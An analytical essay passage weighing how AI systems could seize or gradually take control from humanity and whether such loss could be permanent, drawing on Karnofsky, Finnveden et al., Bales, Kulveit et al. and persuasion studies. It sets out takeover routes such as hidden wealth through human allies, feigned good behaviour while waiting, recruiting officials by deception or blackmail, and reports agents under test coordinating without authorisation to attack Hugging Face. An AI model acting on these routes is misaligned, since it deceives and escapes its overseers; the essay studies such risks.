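Benign custodians are a harder case because they use their power for people's good. On one view that Bales discusses, power over others is domination unless the holder exercises it for their benefit, so these custodians don't dominate anyone. On a stricter view they do, because they *could* turn against the people they look after. Either way, people are disenfranchised, since disenfranchisement concerns who makes the decisions, not how good the decisions are. Benign custody can therefore be complete and permanent disempowerment without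 being a catastrophe on every definition. Bales says that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. He also allows that human disenfranchisement might be just in a mixed society where AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, though it wouldn't follow that anyone should create such a society.

People might also delegate authority freely and keep the right to take it back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents this as a possible improvement because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Properly aligned AI systems could make better decisions and might increase people's effective control of their situation. This seems right as long as people can actually take the authority back. A government that hands its electricity grid to an AI system but could take it back tomorrow hasn't been disempowered.

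For the right to revoke to be real, however, people must be able to notice when something is going wrong, agree to act, make the AI systems comply, and then run the grid themselves or find somebody who can. A legal right could remain in force long after the engineers who knew how to run the grid had retired. Delegation becomes loss of control when taking the authority back would cause more hardship than people could bear, and they may pass that point without anyone noticing.

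The remaining case is a small group of humans who rule everyone else through obedient AI. Most people are then dominated and may be incapacitated. Humanity isn't disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because he counts even the whims of a single dictator as human influence. The difference from AI rule becomes less clear if the dictator dies and the AI systems keep enforcing his orders. Bales concedes that when AI carries out a human plan without humans present, humanity is in a sense still directing civilisation. But no living person could change the plan, so the regime resembles rule by AI in its permanence.

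### Why past tyrannies ended

Econlib's *What the Future Holds* excerpts a chapter in which the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a human tyranny could last indefinitely. He observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" in less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. If these regimes were short-lived because of the nature of totalitarianism, then totalitarianism is probably not a global catastrophic risk. If they were unlucky, later tyrants could learn from their mistakes.

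Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if its later leaders remain as committed as its founders. While freer countries exist, the regime has to expose its potential leaders to the outside world to avoid falling dangerously behind, and what they see there demoralises them. He therefore fears any technology that helps solve this problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government, because it would leave no freer countries for future leaders to see.

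The chapter *The totalitarian threat* says that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. An AI ruler that did not want to remake human character might need much less violence to stay in control than these regimes used.

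Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Quoting the figure on Econlib (2008), he stresses the guesswork involved and tells readers who fear for their own future that they take him too seriously. The figure covers human government, so it can't be reused for AI. It also combines the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it lasts, which are worth separating because the obstacles differ. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

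### What AI rulers could do without

Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, he admitted that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make a much fuller case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They say that a feature of the world is *locked in* at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before it and far fewer outcomes remain at all likely after it. Extinction is one example. They mainly argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They make no comparable claim about how likely this is.

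Their case draws on the ways past states became unstable. One is that rulers age and die. AI systems need not age, and if copies exist in many places, no accident or assassination can remove them all. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also report an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that eliminating ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years.

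Exact copying also protects the ruler's goals. A human founder can pass on his goals only imperfectly, whereas a computer can store the same information several times and correct errors by majority vote. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. More copies reduce the chance much further. Because whole AI minds can be stored as data, the institution could also run an unaltered original centuries later and ask it what the founders would have wanted in a new situation.

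The most important difference between AI rulers and human ones may be that AI rulers wouldn't need human labour or soldiers. Many coups succeed because the army or the security forces launch them, or could stop them and choose not to. A general strike hurts a government that depends on the strikers. If AI systems do the policing, farming and administration, refusing to fight or work has no effect, and people can threaten the regime only by attacking it.

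Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution's AI systems are aligned with its goals, and they explicitly set aside whether stable institutions would be possible after a takeover by misaligned AI. An AI system that escaped human control because nobody knew how to shape its goals might not know how to shape its successors' goals either. It could avoid some of the difficulty by copying itself exactly, but copies may quarrel if each cares about itself, a problem that Finnveden and colleagues raise for copies of human minds. The stability of AI rule is therefore less certain when it begins with an alignment failure than when a united humanity sets it up on purpose.

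### The arithmetic of recovery

Let r be the probability that humans regain control in any given year, if they haven't done so already. If r stays the same, the loss is still in force after n years with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ.

At 1% a year, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after a century. The table gives the result for other rates and periods.

| Yearly chance of recovery | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
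|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% | about 0 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

When several independent things could end a regime, r is roughly the sum of their separate chances. Suppose a dictatorship faces a 2% chance each year of a coup, a 1% chance of defeat in war, a 1% chance of a ruinous succession and a 0.5% chance of a popular revolt. The total is 4.5%, so the dictatorship lasts about 22 years on average. Eliminating the succession risk lowers the total to 3.5% and extends the average only to 29 years, which may be why Sandberg finds that an end to ageing would help dictators so little. Eliminating every risk except revolt lowers the total to 0.5% and extends the average to 200 years.

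Even 200 years is short compared with the future at stake. Suppose that humanity would otherwise control its future for a million years, that each year is equally valuable, and that people recover everything when they regain control. With r at 0.01%, the loss of control lasts 10,000 years on average, and humanity loses about 1% of that future. With r at one in a million, it loses about 63%. A loss of control could therefore last longer than any civilisation in recorded history and still be too brief to count as existential. Full recovery is an optimistic assumption, however, because part of the loss would be permanent if AI systems had used up or destroyed important resources by then.

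A constant rate is also unrealistic. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to secure itself for centuries. Suppose r is 1% a year in the first century and halves in each century after that. Humans then have a 63% chance of regaining control in the first hundred years, but about a 13% chance of never regaining it. With a constant 1%, they would be almost certain to regain it eventually. People's abilities might also decline over the same period, as those who knew how to run a country or a power station died without training anyone. In both cases, most of the chance of recovery comes early.

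### Drift, rivals, revolt and outside shocks

Most objections to permanence are reasons to think that a particular AI regime would eventually fall or change. But r measures how often humans regain control, which could happen much less often than one set of AI rulers replaces another. Similarly, human empires have risen and fallen for thousands of years without chimpanzees gaining any political power.

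One objection is that the AI systems' goals would drift. Error correction protects stored goals, but a ruler also has to learn about a changing world, and learning could alter its goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that goals would survive this than they are of the rest of their argument. They propose frequently resetting AI systems to an earlier state, testing them before they take on important work, and asking several fresh copies to judge difficult questions after hearing the arguments in different orders. In extreme cases an institution could ban philosophy or halt technological progress, although without that progress it might be unable to escape the Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Majority voting among copies also depends on their errors being independent, and an argument that persuades one copy may well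 persuade them all.

Finnveden and colleagues still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. If they are wrong, drift would help humans only if it moved the institution's goals towards giving power back, and random drift is unlikely to do that. Moral reflection might be more promising. Finnveden and colleagues allow that minds with very different starting points might converge if they thought about ethics long enough. AI rulers might then come to care about people, but they could also conclude that people were better off with AIs in charge.

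Bales notes that if no single AI system has a decisive advantage, people could ally with some systems against others and use whatever AI they still controlled. But they would have less to offer allies as their labour and weapons lost importance. Rivalry among AI systems could also leave nobody in charge. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines futures in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, as he thinks it did when farming replaced foraging. He argues that only a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent this. Without any of these, no AI system could lock in its goals, but humans would not control the future either.

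Revolt has a poor record against human dictators. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argued that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline rulers, who Mises believed had to follow public opinion or face overthrow. In a book-club exchange on Econlib about George Orwell's fictional dictatorship, one participant expected factional conflict within the ruling party to destabilise most such regimes long before a natural disaster could. Under AI rule, such conflict would help people only if one faction needed them.

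AI rulers could watch people much more closely than human police can. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI system, as capable as a human, to every person. They report that in 2022, renting computing power probably at least equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost some $700 trillion a year, several times what the whole world produces. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Two decades at the slower rate would reduce the bill to about $19 trillion, and one decade at the faster rate to about $2 trillion. Complete surveillance may not be necessary, since they suggest that a dominant institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. Their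 main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a sufficiently centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack on its computers.

Outside shocks seem the least helpful to humans. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate held, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such disaster within a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the world mainly through dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, and AI systems could run on nuclear power while people starved. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story of the surveillance state, a supervolcano ends the regime but also kills everyone living under it. To restore human control, a shock would have to cripple the machines and leave people able to run the world, as a severe failure of computer networks might. Finnveden and colleagues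 think alien civilisations are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable order, but expect no contact for billions of years.

Nobody knows r, and relying on a single best guess can be badly misleading. Suppose someone thinks r is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The loss then has about a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, because it almost certainly lasts that long if r is one in a million and almost certainly doesn't if r is 1%. Using the average r, about 0.5%, would put that chance below 1%. The estimated chance of permanence therefore depends mainly on how likely one thinks it is that recovery is nearly hopeless. Evidence that most regimes fall quickly does little to lower that probability if AI rule would lack the weaknesses that made those regimes fall.

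## Seizing control without weapons of mass destruction

The weapons objection is that AI systems could gain control only through a plague or a nuclear war. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems with no bodies, and with abilities roughly equal to a skilled person's, could overpower the rest of the world. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is much harsher than subtle manipulation. He imagines them developing biological weapons, among other things, so his argument answers the weapons objection only if it still works without them.

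He asks readers to suppose that humans, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and he considers only whether the systems would succeed.

### The argument from numbers

Bostrom worried mainly about a superintelligence that could outwit everyone or invent decisive weapons. Karnofsky thinks that a very large number of AI systems at about human level would be dangerous enough. Creating such a system, which researchers call training it, takes far more computation than running it afterwards. He adapts estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations, while running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used in training would then run a single copy for

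10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Equivalently, the developer could run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky compares them to a fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

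The estimate depends on the ratio of the computation needed for training to that needed to run each copy, which nobody knows. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run and training took no more, there would be about 30 million copies. A large number of copies would not be enough to take control. Poor people outnumber rich people in most countries but rarely govern, because they own little and find it hard to act together. Karnofsky's AI systems would also need property and a way to coordinate.

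### Money and ownership

If 300 million AI copies each did work worth $100,000 a year, they would earn $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. Competition from so many new workers would probably lower pay, so the total could be much lower. More importantly, the money would go to the companies running the copies. To have wealth of their own, AI systems would have to divert some of that money or earn more in secret.

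Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could acquire resources through human allies. An AI system could give someone a valuable invention or a profitable trading strategy, and in return the ally could rent servers and buy property for it. Everything would officially be in a human's name, so the authorities might find the arrangement hard to detect. This is easy to believe on a small scale, since criminals already hide assets behind front men and shell companies.

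The idea that an AI system could secretly amass wealth on a large scale is conjecture. A secret fund that started with $1 billion and doubled every year would take 17 years to reach $131 trillion, roughly a year's world output, and no large fund has grown at anything like that rate for so long. Property rights also depend on someone enforcing them. A court can freeze a bank account and police can enter a data centre, so an AI system that owned half the world's companies would control them only as long as governments allowed it. Money seems more useful for acquiring other kinds of power than for taking control by itself.

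### Posts in firms and governments

Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it's profitable. Companies would give these systems a part in high-level decisions and let them operate vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. Bales lists a similar assumption, that humans will voluntarily hand over substantial power, among the claims on which the case for disempowerment depends. This assumption is less speculative than most, since organisations already delegate work to AI and have strong commercial reasons to delegate more.

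The conjecture is that AI systems would secretly work together to use these posts for their own ends. An AI system that approves loans can favour some borrowers but can't command an army, so to take control of a country, AI systems would have to misuse many posts at once, or a few crucial ones such as payments, electricity or military communications. Karnofsky imagines that hostile AI systems would mostly behave well while they waited for an opportunity, as people do before a revolution. A company might believe that its AI systems were working on new products when they were using its servers to plan.

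He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, since populations can go from peace to fighting quickly when they see a chance of winning. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI coordinated without authorisation to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible, and then tightened its monitoring. A bid for power would require AI systems to cooperate for much longer, and the systems would probably come from rival makers.

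Karnofsky doesn't think a balance of power between companies and governments would help if their AI systems were willing to cooperate against humans. His argument depends heavily on that willingness. He doesn't specify how the systems would coordinate, noting only that they would have many options, such as sending emails. Communicating would be easier than establishing trust, because AI systems with different goals, like human conspirators, would have to rely on each other to share the winnings and not inform on the rest. Identical copies might find this easier, though people could reward any system that reported a plot.

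### Persuasion and human allies

The evidence is better for persuasion than for the other sources of power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the experimenters didn't tell people whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system.

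The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group shifted opinion relative to the control group, and how many more points AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Shift they produced | Further shift from AI |
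|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers representative of the UK | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The figure for coached debaters is relative to the AI in their own experiment, while the other comparisons use an average across experiments. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

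AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

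In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These are large effects for one short conversation, but most of the change didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. Whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect is unknown.

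These experiments also fall well short of showing that AI could gain political power through persuasion. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger, and the stakes were low. Having the same 14-minute conversation with 30 million voters would take 7 million hours, equal to 17,500 human canvassers working 40-hour weeks for ten weeks. AI could do this work cheaply, but 30 million people would still have to agree to talk, and opposing campaigns would have AI persuaders of their own. Even a decisive victory would normally benefit the party that ran the campaign rather than the AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues worry chiefly that power could flow to whoever can use or build the best systems, which would concentrate it in human hands. They also mention that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them.

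That last possibility seems closer to what a bid for power would need. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems need the help of some people in influential positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AI systems, rather than a majority. He thinks they could recruit these people through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment once AI is in charge. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because no participant had to betray an employer or a country, and changing someone's opinion of a policy by a few points is a very different task.

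### Conventional force

A government that noticed AI systems taking control could send police or soldiers, so the systems would need to resist or control them. Karnofsky imagines that they would first secure a "headquarters", a property with servers and factories where they could operate safely. They might defend it with drones they were already running, or make a deal with a government. From there they could manufacture robots and military equipment, or break into computer systems around the world until they could disable other people's weapons. He suggests that the headquarters, like many small countries, might survive because the losses from attacking it would be too great.

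This is the most speculative part of Karnofsky's argument, and he calls the appendix describing it "necessarily speculative". He is confident that AI systems could find enough security holes because he has a general impression that such holes are widespread. Factories are also hard to hide, and outsiders can cut off their materials and electricity. Karnofsky would reply that he is less committed to any particular route than to the general claim that a huge population of cooperating AI systems would find one.

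Nuclear weapons create a further difficulty. Bales points out that if humans had sufficiently destructive weapons and would still be able to retaliate if attacked, even selfish AI systems might prefer to leave people the Earth and take resources from elsewhere. An open conventional war against a nuclear-armed state could easily turn nuclear, and its deaths would then count as deaths from nuclear war, as in the weapons objection.

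A coup uses a state's own forces. Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government in 1999, and the nuclear weapons the country had openly tested a year earlier played no part. If AI systems ran much of a country's police and army, they might take it over in a similar way. This assumes that governments would give AI systems that much control and keep no reliable way to override them, which is conjecture.

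### Adding up the conjectures

Karnofsky's argument has some steps that must all work and others that can substitute for each other. AI systems would have to want control, coordinate, and avoid being stopped before they were secure. But they might not need every source of power. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three requirements has a 30% chance of holding, and that money, official posts, human allies and conventional force each have a 20% chance of being enough. If all these chances are independent, the probability that AI systems gain control is

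0.3³ × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.027 × 0.59 ≈ 1.6%.

If AI systems needed all four sources, the probability would be only about 0.004%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether one source can make up for the lack of another. The steps are also probably not independent, because very capable AI systems would be better at all of them, including hiding. This could make the overall probability much higher than these figures. People who expect AI to remain only slightly better than humans have reason to choose a lower estimate.

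### The East India Company

Real seizures of power often draw on several sources of power, with one funding the next. The East India Company, a London trading company that came to rule most of India, is a useful test because it was small and foreign and had no weapons of mass destruction. According to DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, its charter allowed it to wage war and run colonies from the start, and it used violence from its first voyage in 1601.

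The East India Company's political rise began in earnest in 1757, when it defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. The Company had about 3,100 men, about 2,100 of them Indian soldiers known as sepoys, against an army of roughly 50,000. Several of the ruler's commanders and the region's most powerful banking family had sided with the Company. It lost 27 men and put one of the defectors, Mir Jafar, on the throne.

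In 1765, after another victory by the East India Company, the Mughal emperor signed over to it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The Arts Desk describes him as forced to sign. According to Open's *The First Predator*, the Company didn't have to give the revenue to the British state because it successfully argued that the grant was its legal property.

Trade and land taxes then paid for more soldiers, as World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company* explains. The army in Bengal grew from 2,900 sepoys after Plassey to 50,000 within a few years, according to a review in Business Standard, which quotes a historian's view that the conquest was "as much bought as fought". By the early nineteenth century the Company had a private army of 250,000, according to Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money*. It also made treaties that gave Indian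 rulers military protection in return for paying for Company troops near their capitals, giving up their independent armies and letting the Company control their foreign relations. Many rulers kept their thrones and much of their internal administration after they had lost the means to refuse the Company's demands.

The Company's rise partly matches Karnofsky's account. It began with a profitable business, recruited local allies, and used its gains to pay for force. StratNews Global also compares the Company to today's AI companies, and denies that military conquest first gave the Company power. That may be true of its early commercial influence, but the tax grant followed two battles, and wars with Indian states continued into the 1840s. Open calls the conquest almost certainly "the supreme act of corporate violence in world history". Famine also killed millions in Bengal around 1770, and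 historians still dispute how much the Company's taxes and grain trading contributed. The case supports the claim that a small group can gain control of a very large population with conventional arms, but not the idea of a bloodless takeover.

The East India Company's conquest of India is weaker as evidence about AI. The Company's agents were people with ships and soldiers, a powerful state backed them, and the Mughal Empire was already breaking up. The example also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because most trading companies never conquered anything. Kokotajlo (2020) similarly concluded from the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century that a small force can occasionally take over large parts of the world quickly. He warned that such cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

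The Company also depended on the people it ruled. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the British government took over from it. This ended the Company's rule, but Indians did not regain control until 1947. An AI regime that relied on human soldiers and officials would have the same weakness. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* treats permanent control as inherent in an AI takeover for long-term purposes. That seems too strong for a regime of this kind, which could make its control permanent only by replacing its human helpers before they changed their minds.

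### Three degrees of coercion

A takeover without mass killing could involve no coercion, coercion by police or conventional arms, or threats to use weapons of mass destruction. The strength of the weapons objection depends on the case.

| Case | Example | Does the weapons objection cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| No coercion | AI systems buy companies, hold official posts and persuade people to accept their decisions. | No |
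| Police or conventional arms | AI-run security forces arrest opponents and suppress protests. | No, unless the conflict becomes nuclear or biological |
| Threatened but unused weapons of mass destruction | An AI system proves that it has a dangerous pathogen, and governments surrender. | In part, since it needs a known weapon but causes no deaths from it |

The case without coercion is the hardest for the critic to accommodate and probably the hardest to bring about on purpose. Unlike in displacement with no bid for power, the AI systems intend to gain control. Even peaceful ownership relies on police to remove trespassers, so "no coercion" can only mean no coercion beyond ordinary law enforcement. If people tried to change the law and take everything back, the AI systems would have to give up control or use force. A takeover could remain free of coercion only if people never seriously resisted,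 or if persuasion kept them from wanting to.

Coercion by police or conventional arms seems the more plausible way for AI systems to hold power against resistance. It might kill a great many people without reaching the threshold for mass killing, which is 10% of the world's population. The Second World War killed roughly 3%. The critic can still object that a conventional war for control of the world would probably turn nuclear. That is a good reason to move part of the probability to the nuclear estimate, but the objection doesn't apply to a series of coups, or to a takeover in which the people who control the warheads have already changed sides.

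Both sides of the dispute have a point about threats. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that AI systems threaten the world with an engineered plague. In three out of five such cases governments surrender, and in the other two the AI systems release the plague and kill most people. A risk estimate that counts only plague deaths would include the two percentage points from attacks and omit the three from surrender. An analyst could define biological risk to include surrender under a biological threat, and the critic would be right that AI adds nothing new in this case. Under either definition, better control of dangerous pathogens would reduce the risk of both the threat and the attack.

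### Bales's two caveats

The East India Company had reason to rule Indians because it wanted their taxes and labour and feared their armies. Bales's first caveat is that there may be no comparable Goldilocks zone for AI systems, in which they are strong enough to rule people but still need or fear them.

He accepts that AI should pass through the zone at some point if it improves fairly continuously. Even then, domination might be temporary. Once an AI system no longer needed or feared people, it might leave them alone, particularly if its goals were modest. But an AI system could also be strong in the ways that help it seize power but weak in areas where human labour is useful.

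Karnofsky's AI systems seem to fit this last description. They are about as capable as skilled people but lack bodies, so at first they would need humans to build and repair things for them. The caveat therefore weakens a scenario about a vastly superior intelligence more than it weakens his. It also doesn't reduce the danger from competition for resources, since AI systems might take land or energy whether or not they had any use for people.

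Bales's second caveat is that an AI system may gain more from trade than from force. Wars are expensive even for the winners, and nations often buy what they want from each other instead. An AI system that attacked people would also invite retaliation. Trade can make peace more valuable to both sides, because a war would interrupt it. Bales cites research suggesting that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many countries can raise it by making each less dependent on any one partner. By analogy, trade might do the most to prevent conflict if there were only one advanced AI system, since neither side could easily find another partner.

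Trade could protect people early on but not later, because its protection depends on what they have to offer. Today they could supply labour, property, and legal permission to operate. If robots replaced human labour and AI systems already owned much of the property, legal permission might be most of what people had left to offer, and an AI system strong enough to ignore the law would have no reason to trade for it.

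Trade can also transfer power. Bales mentions critics who see the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, or China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, as ways for rich states to control poorer ones, and he allows that AI systems might use economic pressure and manipulation similarly. He adds that this complicates the argument for disempowerment, because its proponents must explain why economic relations with AI would leave people without power when trade often benefits both sides. If he's right that trade is often the better option, a violent seizure becomes less likely. That supports doubts that AI will take over by force, but it doesn't support the weapons objection, because AI systems that gained control through trade would not need weapons.

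## Losing control gradually, with no seizure

People could also give up control through ordinary commerce to AI systems that never tried to gain it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which firms, governments and households hand work and decisions to AI one step at a time. Each step makes somebody richer, safer or less lonely. In the end people can no longer influence the institutions that run their lives, although nobody has used a weapon or planned a takeover. If the process could go that far, it would be the clearest counterexample to the weapons objection.

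Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included gradual endings, which he called "whimpers". One was the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values by evolutionary development. Kulveit and colleagues explain why AI in particular might bring this about.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures satisfy human preferences fairly well. They acknowledge that these institutions can be unjust, since markets sustain human trafficking and ideologies have driven people to genocide. They also don't think anything guarantees that the institutions will keep satisfying human preferences.

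Two things keep institutions serving human interests. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on people for labour, taxes, soldiers and attention, so an institution that ruins its people harms itself. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering. The dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

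AI could weaken people's leverage over firms and governments. A strike costs a firm little if the firm can run without the strikers, and a government that raises almost no revenue from its citizens loses little by ignoring them. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, and AI systems may be better than humans at earning those rewards. The economy, culture and the state also influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one can spread to the others. If it spreads far enough, people can't command resources or affect outcomes anywhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe.

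### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for more than a century. The economy is still mostly people making things for other people. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the buyer earns money too.

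Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI might eventually do almost all mental work, including any new work that appears, which would leave workers with nowhere to move. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. Once students expect AI to take certain jobs, fewer of them train for those jobs, which gives firms another reason to automate.

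In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before it takes over the rest. A decade of good pay would therefore be weak evidence against gradual loss of control. But the argument depends on AI being able to do nearly everything employers pay people for. If a large group of tasks still required people, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

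Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all needed human carriers, so a custom that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on material themselves, which removes that limit. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile persona named Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, but the pattern persists partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

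The argument about the state has the most historical evidence. Rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, and profits from AI might have the same effect. A government also can't treat its people too badly while it recruits its soldiers and police from them, and automated forces would remove that restraint. The comparison with oil has limits, because oil states still need human soldiers. Norway also found oil as an established democracy and has remained one, so strong institutions may outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them.

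Some invented figures show how influence can fall while living standards hold up. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60, and the government takes 30% of all income. Its revenue is 30, of which 18 comes from wages. AI then makes the economy five times larger, but wages shrink to a tenth of it. Workers now earn 50, down from 60, and the government collects 150, of which only 15 comes from wages. The share of government revenue that comes from workers has fallen from 60% to 10%.

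Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People get richer, but AI systems make most economic decisions. | AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. |
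| **Culture** | Human art thrives in a niche, while AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. | AI systems make culture mainly for one another, and people become pawns in disputes they can't follow. |
| **State** | Elections continue, but AI systems draft, interpret and enforce the laws. | The state runs without its citizens and treats them as a security risk. |

"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences than ever, although their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. The comparison illustrates the end state well, but it is less useful as evidence about how humans would reach it, because those peoples lost their position largely through conquest and disease.

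### One trip round the loop

In a hypothetical case, a freight company replaces its drivers and planners with AI. Its costs fall, and its rivals copy it or go bankrupt. The surviving companies spend some of their profits on lobbying against a law that requires a human in every cab, and some on advertising and news sites that make the law look backward. Public support for the law weakens, and the government repeals it. The treasury now collects more tax from freight companies and less from drivers, so ministers have more reason to listen to the companies. They spend the extra revenue on automated policing and administration. The former drivers live on state benefits and get much of their news from AI assistants. They struggle to organise a protest that anyone has to heed, and the next industry automates with less opposition.

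Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another can simply move the loss of human control from one to the other. If voters win generous payments from AI profits, citizens come to depend on the state more than the state depends on them. If the state restricts AI-made media to protect culture, it gains power over what citizens see. One of their examples of economic power shaping policy and attitudes is the tobacco industry, which influenced both for decades. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking while the companies were still rich, because doctors and voters had enough influence left to win.

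Whether such a loop runs out of control depends on its strength. Suppose that each point of influence people lose causes, after one trip round the loop, a further loss of g points. If g is less than 1, an initial loss of x grows to

x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g).

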